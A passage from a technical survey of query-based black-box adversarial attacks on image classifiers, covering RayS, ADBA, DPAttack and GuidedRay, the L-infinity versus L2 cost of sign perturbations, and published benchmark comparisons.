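For example, take an eight-pixel image with a flat boundary. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the label when $w\cdot\delta$ reaches 1.2, where

$$w = (-4, -3, 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, -2)$$

is perpendicular to the boundary but not scaled to length 1. The ray distance of a pattern is then $1.2/(w\cdot\theta)$. If $w\cdot\theta$ is zero or negative, the ray never reaches the boundary.

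| Pixels flipped | $w\cdot\theta$ after the flip | Ray distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (all $+1$) | 6 | 0.200 | start |
| 1–4 | 14 | 0.086 | keep |
| 5–8 | −6 | none | undo |
| 1–2 | 0 | none | undo |
| 3–4 | 20 | 0.060 | keep |
| 5–6 | 2 | 0.600 | undo |
| 7–8 | 18 | 0.067 | undo |
| 1 to 7, one at a time | 10 to 18 | 0.067 to 0.120 | undo |
| 8 | 24 | 0.050 | keep |

RayS ends with the pattern $(-,-,+,+,+,+,+,-)$, which has exactly the signs of $w$ and gives the smallest possible L-infinity norm.

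Most of these tests take one query. RayS first submits the new pattern at the current distance, as Sign-OPT does for a new direction. If the label is correct, the flip doesn't help, and RayS undoes it. RayS runs a bisection only if the label is wrong, which takes about ten more queries.

Pixels 7 and 8 show a weakness of flipping pixels in blocks. Flipping pixel 8 alone would have raised $w\cdot\theta$ by 4, but flipping pixel 7 with it lowered the sum by 6, so RayS missed the improvement until it flipped single pixels. Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation.

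Blocks don't help on eight pixels, where they take 14 tests to find a pattern that single flips would have found in eight. But flipping every value of an ImageNet picture one at a time takes 150,528 tests. RayS finishes its first nine levels in 1,022 tests, and each block at the ninth level holds 294 values.

This helps only if neighbouring pixel values tend to have gradients of the same sign. Suppose a flat ImageNet boundary has a normal vector with independent random entries. The best pattern on 512 blocks then has an alignment of about 0.047 with the normal, and RayS needs at least 1,022 queries to find it. With the same number of queries, the estimator that HopSkipJump and GeoDA use would reach 0.066, or 0.053 after rounding the estimate to signs. So in the flat model, any advantage RayS has over these attacks must come from real gradients having the same sign at neighbouring pixel values.

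Chen and Gu also proposed using RayS to detect models whose robustness other tests had overstated, which is how they found the accuracy gaps of up to 28% mentioned in the first section. RayS suits this use partly because it has no step size to tune. Every success is an actual adversarial image within the limit, so accuracy under RayS is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. A model with high accuracy under RayS may still not be robust, because the search is greedy and covers only corners.

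Weilun Chen and colleagues presented the Sign Flip attack the same year. In each round, the attack shrinks the perturbation by slightly lowering the largest change it allows to any pixel value, and it reverses the signs of a few randomly chosen entries. It keeps these changes only if the classifier still mislabels the image. The method is closer to the Boundary Attack's random walk than to the block search of RayS.

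### ADBA compares two patterns at one radius

An attacker can tell which of two patterns is better without measuring either ray distance. If one pattern gets a wrong label and the other gets the correct label at the same radius, the first has the shorter distance. ADBA (Approximation Decision Boundary Approach) uses this comparison to avoid most of the bisection in RayS.

The attack starts with a sign pattern of all ones and a radius of 1, which makes the image pure white. It then takes the blocks in pairs. Flipping the signs in one block gives the pattern $\theta_1$, and flipping those in the other gives $\theta_2$. The attacker queries both patterns at the current radius.

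- If both labels are correct, ADBA keeps the old pattern.
- If only one label is wrong, ADBA adopts that pattern and leaves the radius as it is.
- If both are wrong, ADBA lowers the radius and queries both again. If both labels are then correct, it raises the radius partway back. It continues until the labels differ, and adopts the mislabelled pattern with the radius at which that happened.

In the eight-pixel example, ADBA uses two queries on each of the first two pairs and reaches the same pattern as RayS, with ray distance 0.060, but it has only recorded that the distance is at most 1. For the next pair, flipping pixels 5–6 gives a distance of 0.6 and flipping pixels 7–8 gives 0.067. Both patterns get wrong labels at radius 1, but only the second does at 0.5, so ADBA adopts the second. The four queries for this pair replace the pattern at distance 0.060 with a slightly worse one.

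ADBA accepts such mistakes because avoiding them takes too many queries. In the preprint of *ADBA*, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a version that also compares the winner of each pair with the old pattern. On ResNet-50, the extra comparison raised the average number of queries from 769 to 843 and lowered the success rate from 97.9% to 97.1%. The average also rose on the other five networks, from 7% on VGG-19 to 18% on ViT. The success rate fell slightly on four of them and stayed at 100% on VGG-19.

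The number of queries per pair depends on the radius. Let $a$ be the probability that a ray distance lies below the queried radius. If the two distances are independent and follow the same distribution, the labels differ with probability $2a(1-a)$. This probability reaches its maximum of one half when the radius is the median of the distribution, where $a = 1/2$. At that radius, the attacker needs an average of two attempts of two queries each, or four queries per pair.

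A variant of ADBA called ADBA-md replaces the midpoint of the search range with an estimated median. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to distances measured on ResNet-50, and under this curve the first median lies at about 73% of the current radius. On six ImageNet networks, ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for plain ADBA.

These figures are close to four, but they don't confirm the derivation, because they include pairs that ADBA rejected after two queries. The independence assumption is also doubtful. Late in the search, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ in only a few entries, so their distances must be nearly equal and hard to tell apart. The preprint reports a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with a p-value below 0.000001, to support the assumption of equal distributions. Wang and colleagues read this as showing that the distributions are the same, but a p-value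 that small is evidence that they differ.

The method works well despite these gaps. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, RayS, ADBA and ADBA-md all succeeded on about 99% or more of 1,000 images per network. On ResNet-50, the median number of queries was 721 for RayS, 332 for ADBA and 273 for ADBA-md. Across the six networks, ADBA-md's average number of queries ranged from 42% to 63% of RayS's. The same fitted curve also reduced the number of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

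### DPAttack starts from the image's own frequencies

An all-ones start ignores both the image and the classifier. DPAttack, the 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, instead draws its starting pattern as follows:

1. Separate the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cut each into square blocks, for example of $8 \times 8$ pixels.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform to every block, and compute how much each frequency's coefficient varies from block to block.
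3. Draw Gaussian noise for each frequency with that standard deviation, transform it back to pixels, and keep only the signs.

This takes no queries. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the result has patches of equal sign.

This is based on the idea that classifiers are most sensitive at the frequencies where images vary most. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one frequency at a time in 1,000 ImageNet images and measuring the rise in the loss. In the brightness channel, the correlation between sensitivity and image variation was 0.81 for ViT and 0.70 for an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. They also claim a strong correlation for ResNet-50, but it was only 0.03 in the brightness channel. It was 0.91 and 0.96 in the colour channels, but all three networks were much less sensitive to those channels.

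Even so, the starting direction works well on ResNet-50. Its median ray distance was 0.069, close to the usual limit of 0.05, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise. The paper lists 0.533 for RayS and 0.339 for ADBA, although it describes both starting directions as all ones. With a fixed block size, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 37% of images within ten queries, which leave little room for a search.

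The full attack uses some queries to choose a better starting pattern. It tries several block sizes at the same radius and, if any of the patterns is misclassified, drops those that are still classified correctly. This takes about 15 queries on ordinary networks and about 25 on adversarially trained ones. The attack then compares the resulting pattern with a smoothed pattern of randomly coloured squares and starts from whichever has the shorter ray distance.

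### Flipping runs of equal sign

DPAttack flips each run, a stretch of neighbouring entries with the same sign, as a whole. Halving the list of pixel values, as RayS and ADBA do, would cut through the patches in this start. DPAttack sorts the runs so that those with $-1$ come first, merges them into large groups, and divides the groups as the search proceeds.

An ImageNet image has about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs for block sizes of 4, 8 and 16, so the search has far fewer units than the 150,528 pixel values. Like ADBA, DPAttack compares groups in pairs at a shared radius. When only one of the two patterns produces a wrong label, DPAttack also compares it with an earlier pattern that succeeded alone, whereas ADBA would have discarded the earlier one.

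### What do the theorems establish?

Liu and colleagues give five theorems about how closely these searches approach the signs of the loss gradient $\nabla\mathcal L$. The first concerns random sign patterns. For any vector $u$ of length 1, it asserts that some constant $C \ge 1$ exists such that

$$m \ge \ln(1/\delta)\; e^{C d \zeta^2}$$

random patterns include at least one with alignment $\zeta$ or more, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an alignment of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with probability one half, the formula gives about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ patterns at $C = 1$. It can't hold for every $u$. If one pixel value carries the whole gradient, every sign pattern has an alignment of only $1/\sqrt d$ or its negative. Where it does hold, it shows mainly that guessing is hopeless in high dimensions, and RayS doesn't guess.

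The second theorem concerns the block search of RayS. For the final pattern $\theta^*$,

$$\text{sign}(\nabla\mathcal L)\cdot\theta^* \;\ge\; \frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_1}{G_{\max}}\,(1-\varpi),$$

where $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, $G_{\max}$ limits the size of the largest entry, and $\varpi$ adds up the errors RayS makes in choosing blocks. The left side is the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones. For an ImageNet gradient with Gaussian entries and no selection errors, the bound guarantees about 59% correct signs.

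But the theorem assumes that selection errors are small, which is most of what needs proof. Its proof ranks blocks by the sum of their absolute gradient entries and assumes that flipping a block has a larger effect when its sum is larger. The eight-pixel example contradicts this, because flipping pixels 3–4 (sum 3) shortened the distance, while flipping pixels 7–8 (sum 5) lengthened it.

The third theorem is about DPAttack's start $\theta_0$. With $u = \text{sign}(\nabla\mathcal L)$, it states that

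$$\frac1d\,\mathbb E[\theta_0\cdot u] \ge \gamma - \varepsilon > 0, \qquad \gamma = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \frac2\pi\arcsin\rho_i .$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the correlation at pixel value $i$ between the starting noise and a random stand-in for the gradient, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for the difference between the stand-in and the true gradient. The theorem assumes that $\gamma$ is positive and larger than $\varepsilon$.

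The attack's noise doesn't satisfy this assumption. Its frequencies depend on the image, but its signs are random, and a noise pattern and its exact opposite are equally likely. The expected alignment with any fixed gradient is therefore zero, as it is for plain Gaussian noise. Low-frequency noise can make large alignments more common in both directions, which an attack can exploit by trying several starts and keeping the best. Liu and colleagues report that their start had the highest measured alignment of those they compared on ResNet-50, but the theorem doesn't explain this result.

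The last two theorems compare flipping runs with halving blocks. They assume that the gradient's signs form coherent blocks $B_1, \dots, B_K$ and that the start is weakly correlated with them. Under these assumptions, the expected share of correct signs after any number of queries is at least as high with runs as with halved blocks. The numbers of tests needed are

$$T_{\text{halving}} = \Omega\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^K \log_2\frac{d}{|B_k|}\right), \qquad T_{\text{runs}} = O\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^K \gamma_k\right),$$

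where $\Omega$ marks a lower bound and $O$ an upper bound, both up to a constant factor, $|B_k|$ is the size of a block, and $\gamma_k$ is the number of the start's runs that overlap it.

Liu and colleagues' own measurements cast doubt on the block assumption for the largest gradient entries, where it matters most. Among the top 2% of entries by magnitude, stretches of equal sign average about one pixel in convolutional networks and about two in vision transformers. Liu and colleagues count this in favour of runs, because halving would need 16 or 17 tests to isolate each such short block, while only about one run overlaps it.

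A single pixel overlaps exactly one run, even if that run fits the gradient badly. DPAttack gives all entries in a run the same sign, and on ImageNet it never had to split a run. With $8 \times 8$ blocks, a run averages about 14 pixel values. If the gradient's sign alternates from one value to the next, about half the entries in the run will be wrong with either sign. More flips can't correct them, so DPAttack can't recover the full pattern of signs, which is the task these formulas cover.

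The lower bound for halving also fails when blocks are single pixels. The bound grows as $d\log_2 d$, but on a flat boundary one pass through the RayS hierarchy finds every sign in about $2d$ tests (14 for eight pixels).

The measured alignments support runs better than the theorems do. On average over 1,000 ImageNet images, the search with runs stayed closer to the gradient's signs than a search with halved blocks from the same start. Coarse flips can help even when the largest entries alternate, as long as the signs of the remaining entries agree enough to give a block a clear overall sign.

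### Separating the start from the search

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, swapping one component at a time, which helps locate the source of the improvement. They combined several starting points with both ways of flipping and gave each combination 500 queries per image. The table shows success rates on 200 images per network.

| Start | ViT, halved blocks | ViT, runs | Robust WideResNet-50, halved blocks | Robust WideResNet-50, runs |
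|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| Picture of another class | 76.5% | 76.0% | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| All ones | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Frequency noise | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| DPAttack's full start | 77.0% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

Starting from all ones and halving the blocks is essentially ADBA. Changing only the starting pattern raises ADBA's success rate by 1.5 points on ViT but lowers it by 8 points on the robust network. Changing only the search has no effect, because an all-ones pattern has no runs to follow. Changing both raises the success rate by 10 points on ViT and 5.5 points on the robust network. The 5.5-point gain is only 11 images, so it could partly be chance.

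Runs help most when the search starts from Gaussian noise, which has no spatial pattern to preserve, so the paper's explanation must be incomplete. The benefit may come from the sorting. Since runs with $-1$ come first, the first large group contains nearly all the negative entries, and flipping it produces a pattern close to all ones. The search can thus replace a bad starting pattern in its first few queries, which would explain why it does about as well from Gaussian noise as from all ones.

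The starting point matters most at small query budgets. On ViT, replacing runs with halved blocks changed DPAttack's success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points at budgets up to 100 queries. It lowered the rate by 11 points at 300 queries and by 5 at 1,000. On a CIFAR-10 network, the choice of search never changed the success rate by more than 4.5 points.

### Finding a start for targeted attacks

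All these attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success, and nearly any large change to an image produces one. A targeted attack needs a sign direction that enters the region of one chosen class, and most directions never do. Minimum-L2 attacks avoid this problem by starting from an image of the target class, because the ray from the original image to that image always reaches the target region.

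Yuan and colleagues turn such a picture $x_a$ into a sign direction:

$$\theta_a = \text{sign}(x_a - x).$$

Taking signs discards how much each pixel value differs, so the new ray generally doesn't pass through $x_a$ and may miss the target region. The table gives the share of rays that reached the target class in a test on 5,000 images from each of three datasets, with 200 radii tested along each ray.

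| Dataset | From a picture of another class | From a picture of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

On ImageNet, using a target picture makes success about 20 times as likely, but nine out of ten directions still fail. An attacker therefore has to try several different directions, because similar ones tend to fail together. GuidedRay generates varied candidates from one or more target pictures and converts each into a sign direction. In a preliminary experiment, Yuan and colleagues varied the candidates by adding noise to a target picture, mixing it with another, or using a different one.

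GuidedRay tests each candidate direction with one query, at a single radius, because scanning 200 radii for every candidate would take far too many queries. This can reject a direction that would have reached the target class at another radius, but it lets the attacker test many more candidates. Once a candidate gets the target label, GuidedRay shortens its ray distance with the same block flips as RayS.

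## How large is a sign perturbation when measured in L2?

Every perturbation has both an L-infinity norm and an L2 norm, so sign-based attacks and minimum-L2 attacks can be compared in either. On a flat boundary, the best sign perturbation is typically about 25% longer in L2 than the shortest possible perturbation, but the shortest L2 perturbation is several times larger in L-infinity than the best sign perturbation. Ratios and predictions below that are given without a named paper are calculations from the flat-boundary model, not published results.

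### Converting the limits

If each of an image's $d$ pixel values moves by $e$, the L2 norm of the perturbation is $\sqrt{d\,e^2} = e\sqrt d$. The factor $\sqrt d$ is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues tested attacks on ImageNet with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and, separately, with an L2 limit of 5. A sign perturbation of size 0.05 has an L2 norm of 19.4, nearly four times the L2 limit. To meet the L2 limit, a sign perturbation can change each pixel value by at most 0.0129, or 3.3 on a 0-to-255 scale.

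On CIFAR-10, *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) roughly matches an L2 limit of 1.5 to an L-infinity limit of 7/255. It also notes that 1.5 is noticeably larger than the L2 limits researchers typically use. For an L-infinity limit of 7/255, the formula gives an L2 size of 1.52.

Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 makes the perturbation's L2 norm smaller than $e\sqrt d$. If pixel values were spread evenly over that range, the norm would be $e\sqrt d\,\sqrt{1 - 2e/3}$, which is about 2% below $e\sqrt d$ at $e = 0.05$ and further below it for larger steps. Liu's group measured the starting perturbations of several attacks on ResNet-50 in both norms, and the table compares their averages with the formula.

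| Starting pattern | L-infinity | $e\sqrt d$ | Measured L2 | Measured share of $e\sqrt d$ | Share for evenly spread values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack's frequency noise | 0.078 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 95% | 97% |
| ADBA | 0.354 | 137.3 | 114.9 | 84% | 87% |
| RayS | 0.518 | 201.0 | 147.8 | 74% | 81% |

The measured norms are slightly smaller than the even spread predicts, probably because photographs contain many very dark and very bright values.

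Storing images in 8-bit files also limits how small a sign perturbation can be. The smallest one moves every value by one level, which on ImageNet gives an L2 norm of 1.52. CGBA's median L2 norm on ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries was 0.59. In an 8-bit file, a perturbation that small must leave most values unchanged, which a sign perturbation can't do.

### The L2 cost of equal steps

On a flat boundary, a perturbation with alignment $c$ has L2 norm $r^*/c$, so the cost of using signs depends on the highest alignment that a sign pattern can reach. The alignment of a pattern $\theta$ with the normal vector $w$ is $w\cdot\theta/(\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2)$. The best pattern is $\text{sign}(w)$, for which $w\cdot\theta$ is the sum of the absolute entries, $\|w\|_1$. Therefore

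$$c_{\max} = \frac{\|w\|_1}{\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2}, \qquad \frac{\text{L2 norm of the best sign perturbation}}{r^*} = \frac{\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_1}.$$

In the eight-pixel example from the previous section, $w = (-4,-3,1,2,5,4,3,-2)$ and a perturbation changes the label when $w\cdot\delta$ reaches 1.2. The shortest perturbation that does this has L2 norm $1.2/\|w\|_2 = 0.131$. The best sign perturbation moves every value by 0.05 and has L2 norm 0.141, so it is 8% longer.

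If the entries of $w$ are Gaussian with mean zero, their average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations. The alignment of a sign pattern then can't exceed 0.80, and the shortest sign perturbation that changes the label is $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ times as long as the L2 minimum. If all entries have the same absolute size, the two lengths are equal. If one pixel value determines the label, the sign perturbation also changes the other 150,527 values, which don't affect the label, and is 388 times as long as the L2 minimum.

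### The L-infinity cost of the shortest L2 perturbation

The shortest L2 perturbation is proportional to $w$, so it makes its largest change where $w$ has its largest entry. Compared with the best sign perturbation, its L-infinity norm is larger by the factor

$$\frac{\|w\|_\infty\,\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2^2}.$$

The largest of 150,528 Gaussian entries is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero, so the factor is $4.6 \times 0.80 \approx 3.7$. CIFAR-10 images have fewer entries, so the factor is about 3.0. In the eight-pixel example, the largest change is 0.071 instead of 0.05, a factor of 1.43.

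The table shows how both costs depend on the distribution of the entries, with the dimension of ImageNet.

| Entries of $w$ | Highest alignment of a sign pattern | L2 cost of signs | L-infinity cost of the L2 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform around zero | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 1.25 | 3.7 |
| Laplace (more very large entries) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 6.2 |
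| 90% zeros, the rest Gaussian | 0.25 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Zeros in $w$ make sign perturbations less efficient in L2, because changing the corresponding pixels increases the L2 norm without bringing the image closer to the boundary. These changes don't increase the L-infinity norm.

These costs determine how far away a boundary can be before each perturbation breaks a limit. For Gaussian entries on ImageNet, before clipping, the largest distances $r^*$ are:

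| Limit | Shortest L2 perturbation | Best sign perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| L2 of 5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| L-infinity of 0.05 | 4.2 | 15.5 |

An attacker who uses signs therefore loses a fifth of the distance reachable under the L2 limit, while one who minimises L2 loses nearly three quarters of the distance reachable under the L-infinity limit, even with perfect knowledge of the normal.

Liu's group measured the same asymmetry in starting perturbations. Gaussian noise and ADBA's all-ones pattern had almost the same median L-infinity norm, but their median L2 norms were 46.7 and 121.2. The Gaussian model without clipping predicts that the L2 norms differ by a factor of 4.6, but the measured factor is 2.6. Clipping shortens the all-ones perturbation, which explains only part of the gap between the predicted and measured factors.

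### How many signs have to be right?

An attack seldom finds every sign. Suppose a share $p$ of the signs is right, and whether a sign is right has nothing to do with the size of its entry. The correct signs then contribute $p\,\|w\|_1$ to $w\cdot\theta$, and the wrong ones subtract $(1-p)\,\|w\|_1$. For Gaussian entries, the alignment is

$$c = 0.80\,(2p-1).$$

Increasing the share of correct signs from 60% to 90% raises the alignment from 0.16 to 0.64 and shortens the perturbation from $6.3\,r^*$ to $1.6\,r^*$.

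Signs taken from an estimated normal do better than this, because the estimate is more likely to have the correct sign on large entries. An appendix by Liu and colleagues uses the arcsine law, which gives the share of matching signs between two Gaussian vectors. If the estimate has alignment $a$ with the normal, the share is $p = \tfrac12 + \arcsin(a)/\pi$. Rounding the estimate to signs reduces its alignment from $a$ to $0.80\,a$. The last column below combines these two formulas.

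| Signs right | L2 norm, errors unrelated to entry size | L2 norm, signs of an estimated normal |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | $31\,r^*$ | $20\,r^*$ |
| 60% | $6.3\,r^*$ | $4.1\,r^*$ |
| 75% | $2.5\,r^*$ | $1.8\,r^*$ |
| 90% | $1.6\,r^*$ | $1.3\,r^*$ |
| 100% | $1.25\,r^*$ | $1.25\,r^*$ |

The signs of the gradient's largest entries matter most. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran FGSM with only some of the signs correct, on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Correct signs for the largest 30% of the entries were enough to fool the networks on about 70% of the images. In the Gaussian model, knowing those signs and guessing the rest gives an alignment of 0.47, compared with 0.24 when the known 30% are chosen at random.

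The share of correct signs therefore doesn't determine the ray distance. In the eight-pixel example, a pattern wrong only at pixels 3 and 4 has a ray distance of 0.067, and one wrong only at pixels 5 and 6 has a ray distance of 0.2, though both have six of eight signs right. This weakens a corollary in which Liu's group infer a shorter expected ray distance from better agreement with the gradient's signs, because the inference needs a further assumption about which signs are right.

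Their theorem about random sign patterns fails for Gaussian gradients, as well as for a gradient concentrated in one pixel value, because of the ceiling on alignment. No sign pattern reaches an alignment of 0.9 with a Gaussian gradient, however many the attacker draws. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper limit on the probability of a high alignment, but the theorem needs a lower limit.

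### When does the restriction start to matter?

Rounding an estimated normal to signs lengthens the perturbation by 25% when the true normal is Gaussian, however well the estimate aligns with it. When alignment is low, the increase is about 25% for other normals too, provided that the random error in each entry of the estimate is much larger than the true entry. Each estimated sign is then correct only slightly more often than chance, and the advantage over chance is proportional to the size of the true entry. The signs therefore preserve, on average, the information about size that rounding seems to discard.

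An attacker can make up for this loss with more queries, but only up to a point. The table assumes a Gaussian normal and shows how many labels a single estimate in the whole ImageNet space needs to reach a given L2 norm, with and without rounding to signs.

| L2 norm | Labels, unrestricted | Labels, signs only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10\,r^*$ | 2,400 | 3,800 | 1.6 |
| $2\,r^*$ | 79,000 | 153,000 | 1.9 |
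| $1.5\,r^*$ | 189,000 | 547,000 | 2.9 |
| $1.3\,r^*$ | 343,000 | 3.1 million | 9.1 |
| $1.2\,r^*$ | 537,000 | impossible | – |

The label counts would be far lower in a good subspace, so the ratios are more informative than the totals. Judging by the ratios, a sign-based attack can find a smaller L2 perturbation than an L2 attack at a small budget, since a better starting pattern or search can easily make up for a 25% larger norm. The sign-based attack's disadvantage should grow once the L2 attack gets within about twice the minimum distance, and it can't reach distances below $1.25\,r^*$.

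Published distances roughly indicate the query budgets at which the ceiling matters. In Reza and colleagues' untargeted tests on ResNet-50, CGBA's median distance was 6.03 with 1,000 queries, 1.44 with 5,000 and 0.59 with 20,000. The median minimum distance is therefore at most 0.59, so CGBA's typical alignment is at most about 0.10 with 1,000 queries and 0.41 with 5,000. HopSkipJump's median distance was still 1.79 with 20,000 queries, so its typical alignment was at most 0.33. The ceiling should therefore start to matter in comparisons with CGBA somewhere above 5,000 queries, and should hardly matter in comparisons with HopSkipJump at these budgets.

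### Are real gradients close to Gaussian?

The 25% figure depends on how the normal's entries are distributed for a single image, which the available measurements don't quite settle. Liu's group plotted the normalised input gradient, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, and found that it "closely approximates a Gaussian". If they averaged the gradients pixel by pixel, the result would tend to look Gaussian even if the individual gradients did not. If they averaged the histograms, there could still be large differences between images that the plot doesn't show. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite earlier work that observed that input gradients aren't sparse, which makes the last row of the distribution table unlikely but doesn't distinguish Gaussian from Laplace entries.

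Research on training networks uses the same ratio of norms. Bernstein and colleagues studied training steps that keep only the signs of the gradient in *signSGD* (2018). They measure the density of a vector $v$ as

$$\phi(v) = \frac{\|v\|_1^2}{d\,\|v\|_2^2},$$

which is the square of the highest alignment that a sign pattern can have with $v$. It is 1 if all entries have the same size and 0.64 if they are Gaussian. Their theory favours sign steps when gradients are dense, and they tracked the density through a full training run of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) cites later measurements in which $\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2$ stayed close to the order of $\sqrt d$ throughout training, so the cost of signs didn't grow with dimension. But these are gradients with respect to the network's weights. An attack depends on gradients with respect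 to pixels, which could be distributed differently.

Pixel gradients can become concentrated in fewer entries during fast adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbations made with a single gradient-sign step. This training sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, where the network suddenly resists single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tracked the participation ratio, which measures how many entries effectively carry the gradient. The ratio dropped sharply when the overfitting began, and the angle between the gradient and its sign vector widened. Against such a network, a sign-based attack would need a larger L2 perturbation relative to the minimum, so an evaluator who measured only that attack's L2 norm could overestimate the network's robustness.

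The extra L2 distance a sign perturbation needs also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes leaves the L2 norm of $w$ unchanged but can change its L1 norm. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) found a similar dependence in optimisation. On simple quadratic problems, sign steps beat ordinary gradient steps only when a few directions had much higher curvature than average and were at least roughly aligned with the axes.

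The L-infinity version of GeoDA, which searches along the signs of the estimated normal, provides a partial test with a real attack. With 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, Rahmati and colleagues reported a median L-infinity norm of 0.009 when searching the whole space. This corresponds to an L2 norm of about 3.5, or 3.3 times the L2 version's 1.06. With low frequencies only, the median of 0.003 corresponds to about 1.2, compared with 1.01 for the L2 version. The second ratio fits the predicted 1.25, given the rounding of 0.003, but the first is far above it. The ratio may be smaller for low-frequency directions because smoothing makes neighbouring entries more similar in size, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

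### Clipping and curvature

Clipping changes the lengths of the two perturbations more than the ratio between them. Suppose a tenth of the pixel values are at 0 or 1 and would have to move out of range, independently of the size of their entries in $w$. Neither perturbation can use those values, so the shortest L2 perturbation and the best sign perturbation both become about 5% longer. The sign perturbation is still 25% longer than the shortest one.

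Boundary curvature can change the ratio of the smallest sign perturbation's L2 norm to the minimum L2 distance $r^*$. For a normal vector with Gaussian entries, the best sign direction is 37° from the normal and meets a flat boundary about $0.76\,r^*$ to the side of the nearest point. If the mislabelled region is a ball of radius $10\,r^*$, the boundary bends away from the original image and the ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.29. At a radius of $2\,r^*$ the ratio is 1.54, and below about $1.5\,r^*$ every sign direction misses the region. If the boundary bends towards the original image, the ratio falls to 1.22 at a radius of $10\,r^*$ and 1.11 at $2\,r^*$. Real boundaries curve strongly in only a few directions, so a ball exaggerates the effect for most sign patterns.

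A curved boundary can also have different nearest points in the two norms. Its normal varies from place to place, and a sign perturbation needs the least L2 norm to cross the boundary where the entries of the normal are nearly equal in size. The best sign perturbation may therefore cross far from the nearest point in L2, and its signs may differ from those of the normal at that point.

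## Why are L2 attacks run as baselines for sign-based attacks, and what do the results show?

Researchers run L2 attacks against sign-based ones to find out whether a sign-based attack searches well or only benefits from being scored in L-infinity. In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues gave DPAttack and several L2 attacks the same L2 limit on ImageNet. DPAttack succeeded on more images than any of the L2 attacks with 100 to 1,000 queries, and on about as many as the best of them with 5,000. But two of the L2 attacks scored far below their published results, so DPAttack's real lead may be smaller.

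### What an L2 baseline can show

A test with an L-infinity limit favours sign-based attacks before any search begins. In the previous section's flat model of ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the best sign perturbation can reach boundaries almost four times as far away as the shortest L2 perturbation can. An L2 attack that fails this test may still have found a perturbation with a very small L2 norm, but one that changes some values by more than the limit allows.

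Under an L2 limit of 5, sign-based attacks are the ones at a disadvantage, because even the best sign perturbation reaches only four fifths as far as the shortest L2 perturbation. A sign-based attack that wins here must have found its direction faster. Liu and colleagues give a similar reason for their L2 test. They designed DPAttack for L-infinity and wanted to show that it also works in another norm.

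Researchers can also use L2 baselines to find the budget at which using only signs starts to hurt an attack, which is the point where an L2 attack overtakes the sign-based one.

A baseline that ranks lower overall can still be useful for measuring robustness. Robustness depends on whether any adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit, and an attack that searches differently may find one on images where a higher-ranked attack fails.

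There has been less reason to run sign-based attacks as baselines for L2 attacks. Reza and colleagues mention RayS but note that it handles only untargeted attacks and that its published results use the L-infinity norm.

### DPAttack with an L2 limit of 5

Liu's group tested untargeted attacks on three ordinary ImageNet networks, using 200 images. An attack counted as successful if it found an image that the network misclassified within an L2 distance of 5 from the original. The baselines included BounceAttack, a 2024 method that, like HopSkipJump, estimates the normal to the decision boundary from sampled labels.

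DPAttack appears in two variants. One chooses the block size of its starting noise separately for each image. The other uses the single block size with the highest average success rate across query budgets. The table gives success rates in percent. For BounceAttack, it shows the result from the better of two starting methods.

| Network | Queries | HopSkipJump | BounceAttack | SurFree | Tangent Attack | CGBA | DPAttack, fixed block | DPAttack, block per image |
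|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| | 500 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 34.5 | 32.0 |
| | 1,000 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| | 5,000 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 34.0 | 67.5 | 63.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| | 500 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 |
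| | 1,000 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 22.5 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 33.5 | 44.0 |
| | 5,000 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 53.0 | 66.0 | 37.0 | 67.5 | 66.5 |
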